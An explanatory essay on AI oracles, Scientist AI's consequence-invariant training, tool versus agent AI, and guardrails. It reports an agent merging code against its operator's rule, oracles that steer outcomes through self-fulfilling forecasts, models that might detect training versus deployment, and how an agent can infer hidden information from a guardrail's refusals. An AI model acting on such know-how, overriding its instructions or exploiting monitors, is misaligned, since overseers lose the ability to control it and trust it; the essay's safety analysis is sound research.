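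## Oracles trained to have no stake in the outcome

A software barrier has to separate two components, but an oracle is a single model that both contains knowledge about the effects of its answers and chooses those answers. Designers have therefore tried leaving that knowledge in place and removing the oracle's incentive to use it.

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom reviewed ways to control an oracle. Some were physical, such as cutting the oracle off from networks or resetting it after each question. Even with these in place, a very capable oracle might persuade or mislead the person reading its answers. Other methods were meant to control the oracle's goals. The paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

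Training an oracle to be accurate can be harmful, because it can improve its accuracy by changing the world to fit its answers as well as by predicting better.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A performative prediction is one whose publication changes the thing predicted. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, uses a football example in its explainer *The Case for Scientist AI* to illustrate the incentive to make a prediction come true. A Brazil player who wants to predict the World Cup correctly can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly.

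An oracle can't affect an outcome by playing badly, but it can affect one through the people who act on its answers. Suppose lenders ask an oracle how likely a manufacturer is to go bankrupt this year. If nobody sees the answer, the chance is 20%. If the oracle publishes a low number, lenders renew their loans, and if it publishes a high one, they pull out. The table uses invented figures and the same Brier score as the forecasting experiments. A lower score is better.

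| Published forecast | Chance of bankruptcy after lenders react | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.25 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.02 |

Forecasts of a 10% and a 98% chance that the company fails would both turn out to be right. But a nearly certain event is easier to predict well, so an oracle rewarded for its score does best by saying 98%, which frightens the lenders and ruins a company that would probably have survived. Its record would still look excellent to anyone who checked it. This is a leak in the sense used here, because the oracle would have given a different answer if that forecast had not affected the lenders.

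### Scoring only the hidden answers

Armstrong later worked with Xavier O'Rorke on a design called the counterfactual oracle, which removes this incentive by changing when the oracle is scored. The oracle writes its answer, and a random device then decides whether anyone will see it. Suppose the device hides one answer in a hundred. A program stores the hidden answer, waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The other 99 times, people read the answer and the oracle gets a fixed reward, c, whatever happens next. So

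expected reward = 0.01 × (reward for accuracy when hidden) + 0.99 × c.

The oracle can't change the second term. It can improve the first only by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer, and in that case the manufacturer has a 20% chance of bankruptcy. A forecast of p then has an expected Brier score of (p − 0.2)² + 0.16, which is lowest when p is 20%. A forecast of 98% would score about 0.77, because nobody would read it and be frightened by it.

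The oracle learns slowly because 10,000 questions produce only 100 scores. Hiding more answers would speed up its learning, but people would have to go without those answers, some of which they might badly need.

The oracle's answer also describes a world in which nobody has read it. In the example, the oracle's forecast is 20%, but the chance rises to 30% once lenders read it. People sometimes want such a forecast, since learning that a dam will fail if nobody is warned is a good reason to repair it. But the design is poorly suited to advice, which can't be tested unless somebody follows it.

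No one can be allowed to see the hidden answers, so an engineer who looks through the logs could spoil the setup. The oracle must also be unable to predict which answers the device will hide. If it could, it would have no reason to be accurate when people were reading, because its reward for those answers is fixed regardless of accuracy.

The design also doesn't stop another AI from manipulating people through the oracle. Suppose people ask the oracle to predict the text of a report that experts will publish next year, and the experts have another AI write it. An accurate oracle would reproduce whatever that AI wrote, including any attempt to manipulate the reader. And the design assumes that the oracle is pursuing the score its designers set, but training could have given it some other goal.

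### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design lets people see every answer but makes the oracle choose from a short list they wrote in advance. A chemist might list sixteen molecules and ask which one to test first. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this one can be rewarded for how well its advice works. Each question is separate, so the oracle has nothing to gain later from giving a bad answer now.

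A choice among sixteen options carries four bits, far too few for a persuasive argument or a hidden computer program. The limit weakens as people ask more questions, because 250 such answers carry 1,000 bits, enough for a message of about 125 characters. The main drawback is that someone must already have thought of the right answer. People must also be sure that every option is safe to follow.

The list limits how elaborate a manipulation can be, but it doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate. The bankruptcy table has only four forecasts, and an oracle rewarded for accuracy would still choose 98%. Hiding some answers and scoring only those would fix this case, but it would bring back the other design's drawbacks.

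### Recording who said what

Both designs would allow an oracle to have goals but set its rewards so that it gains nothing by influencing people. Bengio and colleagues instead want to train a predictor that is very unlikely to develop preferences about the world. They think models develop unintended goals because developers train them to imitate people, who have goals such as staying alive, and then reward the models for responses that people like.

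To avoid imitation, Bengio and colleagues would rewrite the training data before training the predictor on it, a step they call contextualization. Most text would become a record that someone said something, with the source and date. A statement on a website that the Earth is flat would become "this website said in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true. Only direct measurements, the output of computer programs and proven results would appear as plain facts.

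The predictor has to explain these records. When someone claims X in a record, training makes the predictor also estimate the probability that X is true and consider whether its truth would explain the claim. People can then ask the predictor whether X is true, instead of what a person would say about X. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that such a model wouldn't give a high probability to the Earth being flat even if many people said it was, because a group with shared false beliefs would explain the records better.

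The target for training is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining prior beliefs with the evidence. In the paper's notation,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

P₀ is the prior, Dₙ is the fixed set of n records, y is the statement and x is any context given with it. Suppose y is that a food additive is safe, with a prior of 50%. The maker says on its website that the additive is safe. It would say so 95% of the time if the additive were safe and 90% of the time if it weren't, so this record raises the probability only to 51%. If safe additives pass a laboratory test 95% of the time and unsafe ones pass 10% of the time, a pass would raise the probability from 50% to 90%.

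Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for every statement in English, so a neural network, Q, learns to approximate it. Q can answer immediately, or a second component, the Explainer, can suggest intermediate statements for Q to judge first, much as a proof sketch helps a mathematician judge a theorem. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because it depends only on the prior and the evidence, though it can still be wrong if either is poor.

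### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training never rewards, penalises or selects a predictor based on the effects of releasing its predictions. The set of records stays fixed during training. Developers can't use the outcomes of released forecasts to adjust the predictor or to choose between saved versions of it. If a released forecast bankrupts a company, the bankruptcy can appear in the records for a later training run, but only as one more event to explain.

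In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the programme, Bengio (2025) explained that even future accuracy should not be used as a reward, because a predictor trained to reduce its future errors could gain by biasing its forecasts so that engineers gave it more computing power. He would rule out rewards based on simulated effects for the same reason, since a model can anticipate an influence it hasn't yet had.

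The predictor may still know what its answers would cause. Developers train it to answer questions such as "if we publish a forecast of 98%, will the manufacturer go bankrupt?", and it needs that knowledge to answer them well. The barrier only keeps the effects of its answers from shaping it during training.

The paper also states the requirement mathematically. If two futures are interchangeable under the prior, meaning that they are equally likely and the past doesn't favour either, training must not favour a predictor that brings about the first over an otherwise identical one that brings about the second.

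Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line each turn. The chance of a move to the right equals the forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could steer the marker to +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it was to the right. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated and would earn a better Brier score than forecasts of 50% (0.1875 against 0.25).

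Left and right are mirror images in this example, so a predictor that satisfies the requirement and forecasts a 75% chance of a move right at +5 must also forecast a 75% chance of a move left at −5. That move takes the marker away from +10, so no such predictor can steer the marker to +10 from every position. Such a predictor can still steer the marker to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

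In practice the requirement applies to the training process, because a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors. Training could still accidentally produce a predictor that steers towards +10, but this would be no more likely than producing one that steers towards −10, unless the random starting point already favoured one side. The protection also depends on how many interchangeable futures there are, and some events, such as a bankruptcy, have no obvious mirror image. The researchers call this dependence "a critical caveat" and leave it for later work. They also admit that outsiders would struggle to verify the property by testing a finished predictor.

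### Deciding what to release

The predictor doesn't publish its own answers. A scaffold asks it questions and decides what to release. For a performative question, the scaffold looks for a forecast q that the predictor would still give if q were published:

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)).

The word "do" marks an action, not a piece of evidence. In the bankruptcy example, 10% and 98% both satisfy the equation. The scaffold chooses between them using explicit rules that people can audit, and might choose 10% because it leads to less harm. If no forecast satisfies the equation, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest.

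The released answer then depends on what it would cause. Bengio and colleagues allow this here because the influence comes from a written rule, which people can read and object to. That is much harder to do with a preference hidden in a network's weights. The influence would still be a leak if the barrier were supposed to keep consequences out of answers altogether.

The scaffold also has a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate the harm an answer would do. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to serious harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

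The paper's guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the answer is released with the log-odds if it is withheld. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. If that probability is 1% without the answer and 30% with it, the log-odds rise from −4.60 to −0.85, an increase of 3.75, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer.

If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1, each would pass the guardrail, but together they could raise the chance of harm from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues point out that checking answers one at a time doesn't guarantee that the guardrail is safe enough over a whole deployment. They have to assume that it would be if it used the exact posterior.

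### The safety bound

An imperfect predictor could still be dangerous, for example by repeatedly telling the guardrail that harmful answers are safe. The paper calls a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, deploying it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. The main theorem says that, at any point in training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

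R_shell describes predictors before training. We can group every predictor that random starting weights could produce into narrow bands by its distance from the posterior, as measured by the training objective. R_shell is the highest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band.

Training moves predictors towards better bands, but within a band it may also favour dangerous predictors over harmless ones, which the researchers call enrichment. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises the dangerous fraction in any band.

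Suppose R_shell is 10⁻⁹, so at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band. With an enrichment of 10³, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. With an enrichment of 10⁸, it is at most one in ten. The starting predictors are equally harmless in both cases, so a small R_shell doesn't establish that the risk is low unless C_bad is also known. At an enrichment of 10⁹ or above, the upper bound is 1 or more, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

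The proof is short. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over the bands is too. Showing that C_bad and R_shell are small is the difficult part.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users to allow such harm. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

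The researchers say this number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The number could be far too optimistic, because a predictor that wrongly treated agreeing with distressed users as harmless might make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If 1% of the predictors in a band did this, R_shell would be about 10⁻², and an enrichment of 100 would make the bound useless.

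Bengio made a similar argument in his talk, using the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, a random player's chance of winning is about 10⁻²⁰⁰. But computers play Go better than any person, because training rewarded them for winning. Training can therefore find something that is almost impossible to hit by chance, in this case by raising its probability by a factor of roughly 10²⁰⁰. The safety argument relies much more on withholding the reward than on the rarity of dangerous predictors.

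Even without such a reward, training could favour dangerous predictors by accident. Training responds to features such as the size of a predictor's errors and the direction in which small changes would reduce them, and some of these features might happen to be more common among dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues, who describe this possibility in an appendix, expect any such correlation to be weak. They suggest checking whether the features can be used to pick out predictors that fail a substitute test for danger, and this check could be tried on small models.

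### What is proved and what is argued

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given a finite C_bad and no bands that were empty at the start |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the paper's model |
| Confident answers that the posterior doesn't support become rare | Proved, if the predictor converges on the posterior |
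| R_shell is small for serious harms | Argued, not measured |
| Consequence-invariant training keeps C_bad small | Argued, not measured |
| The predictor understands factual statements as people mean them | Assumed, with supporting arguments |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior is safe over a whole deployment | Assumed |

A simpler result doesn't need C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as a guardrail that uses the posterior. This result still relies on the last assumption in the table, and it doesn't establish how much computing power is enough.

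LawZero claims in its explainer that this kind of training "does not produce a schemer". The paper supports only the weaker claim that a schemer would be unlikely if two numbers are as small as the researchers expect. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, tampering with the training data, or agents that someone builds from the predictor.

### Objections and replies

A company might train several predictors, release them all and keep the one whose forecasts turned out best. Even if each training run followed the rules, the company would be selecting a predictor based on the consequences of its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues forbid this too, and require developers to choose between versions using only measurements on the fixed data.

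This has to be a rule for the company as well as for its software, and the company will face commercial pressure to break it. A single breach would do limited damage, because picking one predictor out of 20 can make a dangerous choice at most 20 times as likely, which would raise a probability of one in a million to one in 50,000. But if the company built each generation from the winner of the last, seven rounds could multiply the risk by up to 20⁷, or about 1.3 billion, which would cancel an R_shell of 10⁻⁹.

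A network trained to predict might develop an internal planner with its own goals, even though nothing rewarded those goals. The paper argues that a hidden planner could do harm only through a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, which the bound already counts as dangerous. The training objective also penalises wrong answers, and developers must include enough questions about harm for errors on them to matter.

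The first part of this reply is correct but doesn't show that hidden planners are rare. A planner that was wrong only on the few questions that mattered to its goals would add very little to the total error. Whether training tends to produce planners depends on C_bad, which nobody has measured.

The paper's predictor does not start from an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people. But in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Patriquin's (2026) profile of LawZero, a vice-president said that LawZero might work with companies to build its methods into their models. The bound would provide little information about such a system, because its starting weights would be far from random.

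A model might represent a danger internally but leave it out of its answer when asked about it. Researchers call the problem of getting such information out of a model eliciting latent knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved it. Their predictor has to state its intermediate reasoning in ordinary language, and that reasoning has to contribute to the answer, but some of what the predictor represents may not be expressible in words.

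Bengio argues that a guardrail can tolerate the remaining problem, which is that the predictor may say "unknown" when it does know. He says its confident answers become trustworthy with enough data and computing power, and a cautious guardrail can then block anything the predictor is unsure about. This works only if the predictor's words keep their ordinary meaning. When asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio mentioned the risk of the meaning of a statement such as "this is harmful" drifting during training. He had arguments that this shouldn't happen but couldn't rule it out, and suggested testing for it.

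The approach depends on sorting text correctly into facts and claims, but the paper lists only what the sorting procedure must achieve and gives no algorithm for it. When in doubt, Bengio and colleagues would treat nearly everything as a claim, which is sensible because a false statement does little damage if it is recorded as a claim.

Deciding what counts as a fact is still hard. LawZero's explainer gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, whereas the paper would record a published scientific theory as a claim by its authors and leave the predictor to assess it. Either choice could work, but someone has to make it for billions of documents, and labeling a false statement as fact would teach the predictor that it is certainly true.

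Some critics doubt that a system can learn what causes what from text alone, since a correlation can have several explanations. The records it trains on would include the results of other people's experiments, which answers much of this objection. The critics also expect an AI that can run experiments to overtake one that can't. Under the paper's proposal, people or the scaffold could run new experiments and add the results to the data for a later training run. This is slower than letting the model learn as it goes, so the worry about competition is reasonable.

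When Rob Wiblin interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, he raised the objection that anyone could make an agent by asking the predictor which action would best achieve a goal, as the server program did earlier. Bengio agreed and said he now plans to do this deliberately. He hopes to keep the safety guarantees by having the predictor report a confidence level for each estimate and rejecting questions on which it is unreliable. The July paper leaves agents for future work, so its theorem doesn't cover them.

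### Comparison with human advisers

The 2003 settlement over Wall Street analysts' pay also tried to remove an adviser's stake. It only partly worked, because regulators could change how banks paid analysts but couldn't remove analysts' ties to their colleagues or their hopes for a better job.

Scientist AI is more ambitious, because its designers control all of its training and can try to prevent a stake from forming. A counterfactual oracle is closer to the settlement. It resembles an analyst whose bonus depends only on forecasts that stay sealed until the end of the year. She has no financial reason to slant the forecasts she publishes, but she may have other reasons.

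Managers also decide which analysts to keep. An analyst whose pay did not depend on banking could still lose her job for annoying a client, and her colleagues would notice. Selecting between training runs puts the same kind of pressure on predictors, even if they have no information about the selection.

The settlement has one clear advantage in evidence, because researchers could compare thousands of recommendations from before and after it. Nobody can yet make that comparison for a predictor trained to have no stake in the outcome.

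### What LawZero has tested

The one experiment listed on LawZero's *Research* page tests Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, not the predictor. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity while they read a particular sentence, either by switching some of it off or by adding random noise, and then asked the models which sentence was affected. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. With examples in the prompt, they could also learn to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart.

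The result matters for oracles because developers sometimes use dropout, which switches off parts of a network during training. A model that can detect dropout might be able to distinguish training from real use and behave differently in each. The experiment doesn't show that any model does this.

LawZero now has the resources for larger tests. In July, it announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate the main parts of Scientist AI at scale (LawZero, 2026). In September, it announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero's first goal is a guardrail for other companies' models, and it plans to demonstrate working products in 2027.

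A working guardrail would show that the predictor is useful, but not that C_bad or R_shell is small. To test whether they are small, Bengio and colleagues propose training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, while finding none would only weakly support it. A first test that takes less compute would be to put small predictors in a world like the one with the marker, train some with consequence-invariance and others on the accuracy of their released forecasts, and see which learn to steer.

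## Tool AI, guardrails and acting on predictions

Even a predictor with no stake in the outcome is useful only if someone acts on its answers. With a tool AI, a person decides whether to act and can reject a bad recommendation. This protects people only if they check the tool's recommendations and keep using tools when agents are available.

### The argument over tools

Karnofsky made the case for tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity that hoped to develop a mathematical theory of how to give a powerful agent good goals. He put the chance of disaster from such an agent above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. A tool provides feedback before anyone acts. In the server example, the company's staff could read that restoring last night's backup would probably destroy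 the day's data, and rewrite the goal.

Some critics told Karnofsky that a tool would have to act to collect the data it needed. He replied that it could work from the data it had and report what further data would help. Others expected someone to build an agent anyway, to get ahead of rivals. He thought that anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of safe agents, and that the remedy was therefore security measures to stop people from launching dangerous ones. This is a good reply to the institute, but it implies that tools keep people safe only while something else keeps dangerous agents out of use.

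Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that a tool for hard problems would be much more complicated than Google Maps. A driver can judge a route by looking at it, but if a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted, so they need an explanation. To choose a good one, the tool has to predict how each possible explanation would change the user's beliefs, which makes explaining an action aimed at the user. If programmers score the tool on results, it may give a false explanation that leads the user to the right choice, and if they score it on how pleased the user is, it may flatter the user.

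A program could avoid much of this with a fixed display, which always lists the same predictions in the same order, whatever effect they have on the reader. But a fixed display of a very complicated plan may be unreadable, so people would still have to trust the tool or reject its most valuable advice.

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's impression that software naturally makes suggestions. A car adjusts its stability control without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Programmers include a person when the advice is worth the delay, but often it isn't.

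Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* bases an economic argument on this point. As a machine gets faster at its part of a job, the person's part takes up more of the total time. Suppose an agent needs 60 minutes to change a program and a person needs 10 minutes to check the change. Skipping the check saves a seventh of the time. If a newer agent makes the change in five minutes, skipping the check makes the whole job three times as fast. The company then has more reason to drop the reviewer, even though the reviewer is no worse at checking.

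The reviewer may also stop being useful. In chess contests that let people use computers, the human players at first chose most of the moves, and later picked from the computer's suggestions. Gwern writes that from about 2007, the humans' mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described a milder version of this at work. He would write a program that answered a question, and once its answers were reliable, he would let it act with as little human input as possible.

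Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as faster. An agent can do whatever a tool does, because it can choose only to report. It can also choose which data to collect next, and so learn more from the same effort. The argument is persuasive about performance, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps. It doesn't show that agents are safe, and Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow their adoption.

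In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubted that companies would need one general agent, because separate AI services could do each of the jobs they want done. A translation service might draw on deep knowledge of psychology and chemistry, but it only translates text. Drexler's approach therefore limits the task rather than the knowledge, which fits the finding that capable planners need broad knowledge of the world. In cancer research, different services could model cells, propose experiments and compare budgets, while researchers, doctors and regulators made the decisions between these steps. The law already requires much of this oversight, so removing it would not simply improve efficiency.

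Drexler agreed that competition would push people to hand over decisions where speed matters, such as launching defensive missiles. Strategic decisions are less urgent because people revise strategies over months or years. A system that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options, so a leader who makes the final choice loses little time and keeps her authority. This is the best answer to Gwern's argument about speed. Its weakness is that strategy is partly made up of small decisions. If a company's AI agents choose every supplier and price, they may settle most of its strategy before the board meets. He also acknowledged that people could use advanced services to build dangerous agents.

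### How much products now do by themselves

The best evidence comes from programming, where agents are widely used and leave records. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a pull request is a proposed change to a project. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share is probably higher.

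The speed of this change supports Gwern's view. But a pull request is also a recommendation, since it doesn't alter the project until someone merges it, and agents' pull requests go through the same review as everyone else's. Both points support Karnofsky and Drexler, as long as a person does the reviewing.

An AI often does at least some of the reviewing. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In it, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written, though some of these organisations may also have people review it. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck for 45%, as Gwern's argument predicts. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so its figures need some caution.

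One study counts against the idea that agents make human reviewers careless. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers across 103 projects. After agents arrived, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same changes occurred in comparison projects without active agents, so something else was probably responsible. Developers who worked with agents tested their code slightly more.

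Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, support both sides. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

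Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, which supports Drexler's expectation that people would keep control of the most important decisions. However, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. Claude classified the actions from limited context, and the data end in early 2026.

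Since then Anthropic has made auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether each command may run, the default for most new Claude Code sessions from 14 August 2026. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, gives nearly the same reason as Gwern, that a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Gwern has therefore largely been right about the direction of change in programming. Drexler's claim about strategic decisions is still open, because records of code and commands show little about who sets a company's goals.

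### When a recommendation amounts to a decision

Yudkowsky admitted in 2012 that he hadn't made much progress on specifying what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion. One way to measure it is the leak test, in which we hold the situation fixed, replace a good recommendation with a bad one and see whether the person's answer changes. If the person approves both, the tool has in effect made the decision.

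Anthropic ran a very similar experiment, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In it, 1,053 paid professional testers worked with a coding agent that asked their permission before running commands. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The other 86.4%, about 910 people, let it through, just as if nobody had been reviewing. Auto mode's classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands.

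In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because nearly all the requests may be harmless. The substituted command is much better evidence, because a careful reviewer should have refused it.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a mistake. But they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its classifier did better. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) still found the main conclusion believable. He wrote that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep anyone safe, but noted that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* gives earlier figures, in which the classifier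 missed 17% of real cases where an agent had gone too far, and Anthropic warned against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

The experiment is strong evidence against constantly asking for permission, but weaker evidence against tool AI as Karnofsky described it. A permission request shows one command to approve or reject, whereas his tool would show the likely results and the alternatives. A manager who makes one important choice a month, with a day to think about it, might also do far better than a programmer who answers a hundred prompts in an afternoon.

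When a person chooses from a tool's shortlist, the tool has still made much of the decision. Picking one plan out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. If a tool cuts the 1,000 down to three, it supplies about 8.4 bits and the person supplies at most 1.6. The person's share may still be the important part, for example if the three plans differ mainly in how much risk patients bear. It matters much less if the three are nearly identical, or if the tool left out the plan the person would have wanted.

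Reviewers also need a way to tell when a recommendation is wrong. In the survey that Kerner reported, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. An organisation could test its reviewers by occasionally giving them bad recommendations under safe conditions, as Anthropic did, and counting how many they reject.

Telling an agent to leave a decision to people may not be enough to ensure that it does. In *Only the Human Merges*, Grazier (2026) describes a project in which he wrote a rule that his agents must never merge changes. On 24 September an agent merged one. Four days later he removed the agents' permission to merge on the server, and by mid-November none had merged another. This is only one project, but it fits the experiments in which instructions failed to keep models from using what they knew.

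### What a guardrail's answers give away

A guardrail, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous commands, doesn't get tired, but it can leak information if it uses predictions that the agent lacks. Suppose a bank's trading agent proposes to bet on a fall in a manufacturer's shares. The guardrail has access to the lending desk's files, which show that a takeover is coming, so it predicts a large loss and blocks the trade. The agent has never seen the files, but the refusal is evidence that they contain good news about the manufacturer. If the agent buys the shares as a result, the barred information has influenced its trading.

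A bank's risk managers create the same problem when they cut a trader's limit, and Haselmann and colleagues found this route plausible in the German records. A limit is an amount, so a single change can show how worried the risk managers are, but limits don't change with every trade. A guardrail may only approve or reject proposals, but it can do so thousands of times a day, and the agent's proposals determine what it checks.

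Information theory sets a ceiling on how much the answers can reveal. Let G be the guardrail's answer, K the predictions hidden from the agent, X what the agent already has, and r the share of requests that the guardrail refuses. Then on average

I(K; G | X) ≤ H(G) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r).

If the guardrail refuses 5% of requests, a refusal carries 4.32 bits of information because it is rare, and an approval carries 0.074. The average is 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074, or about 0.29 bits per answer. Over 10,000 requests, that is roughly 2,900 bits, enough for about 360 characters of text.

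The real amount of information is usually lower, because an agent learns nothing from a refusal it could have predicted, and one hidden fact may cause many refusals. But the total is a poor measure of the damage, since one refusal about one share could be worth more to a trader than a thousand refusals about file permissions.

The ceiling on what the agent can learn from each answer also rises with the refusal rate, from 0.08 bits if the guardrail refuses 1% of requests to one bit if it refuses half. Operators should therefore treat a rising refusal rate as a warning that the agent is proposing worse actions and may be learning more from each answer.

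### Why a silent guardrail can't guard

The table uses invented figures to show why a guardrail fails if its answers reveal nothing. In this example, 5% of an agent's requests are harmful, and only the guardrail can identify them.

| Guardrail | Harmful requests it blocks | Harmless requests it blocks | Information about harm per answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.286 |
| Good | 90% | 1% | 0.205 |
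| Weak | 15% | 3% | 0.008 |
| Random | 5% | 5% | 0 |

The random guardrail reveals nothing about which requests are harmful because it blocks harmful and harmless requests equally often. For the same reason, it could stop 90% of the harmful ones only by blocking 90% of all requests. To do better, a guardrail has to respond differently when it predicts harm, so anyone who sees its responses can learn something about the prediction. The weak guardrail catches about as many harmful requests as Anthropic's testers did. Its responses reveal almost nothing about which requests are dangerous, and for the same reason it provides little protection.

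A rule based only on what the agent already knows avoids the leak. For example, the agent learns nothing about a takeover from a ban on trades above €1 million. But the ban also can't stop a small trade that the lending desk's files show to be a mistake.

### Ways to reduce the leak

The simplest remedy is for the guardrail to answer fewer requests. At a 5% refusal rate, an agent limited to 100 requests can receive at most about 29 bits of information. After those requests, it has to stop or continue without checks, which is a serious drawback in a long task. The guardrail could instead give one answer for a plan of twenty steps, but one harmful step would then block the other nineteen, and the refusal wouldn't identify which step to change.

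Coarser answers also help, since a plain yes or no can reveal far less than a probability of harm given to the nearest percentage point. But an agent that gets no reason for a refusal may be unable to correct an honest mistake in its plan. CaMeLoT, by contrast, explains its objections to the planner.

Delay works when the barred information soon goes out of date. If the trading agent received its answers only after the takeover became public, a refusal would give it no advantage. But the agent would also miss most of the trades it was built to make, and a company can't wait a week for permission to restart a failed server.

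The system could also carry out a fixed, safe action whenever the guardrail refuses, as Bengio and colleagues allow in their Scientist AI design. If that action is to leave the bank's portfolio unchanged, the agent need not receive a refusal, but it will probably notice that nothing has changed the next time it checks the portfolio. If it doesn't notice, the result could be worse. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes its backup has gone through might delete the original files.

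Separate operators can keep the agent from learning about refusals without misleading it. When the guardrail refuses, the task stops, and someone who does not direct the agent decides what happens next. That person might start a fresh copy of the agent with no record of the refusal. Similarly, a bank's control room can look into a trade without telling the trader what prompted the inquiry. This arrangement takes staff time, and an operator who handles hundreds of refusals a day may become as careless as the testers. The developers must also keep the log of refusals out of later training, or the next version of the agent could learn about them from it.

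Willison prefers to reduce what the guardrail has to do. Anthropic had commissioned tests in which outsiders hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and said he would focus on running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Such agents can do fewer jobs. But if restricting access cut the share of requests that needed refusing from 5% to 1%, the most each answer could leak would fall from 0.29 to 0.08 bits, without weakening the guardrail.
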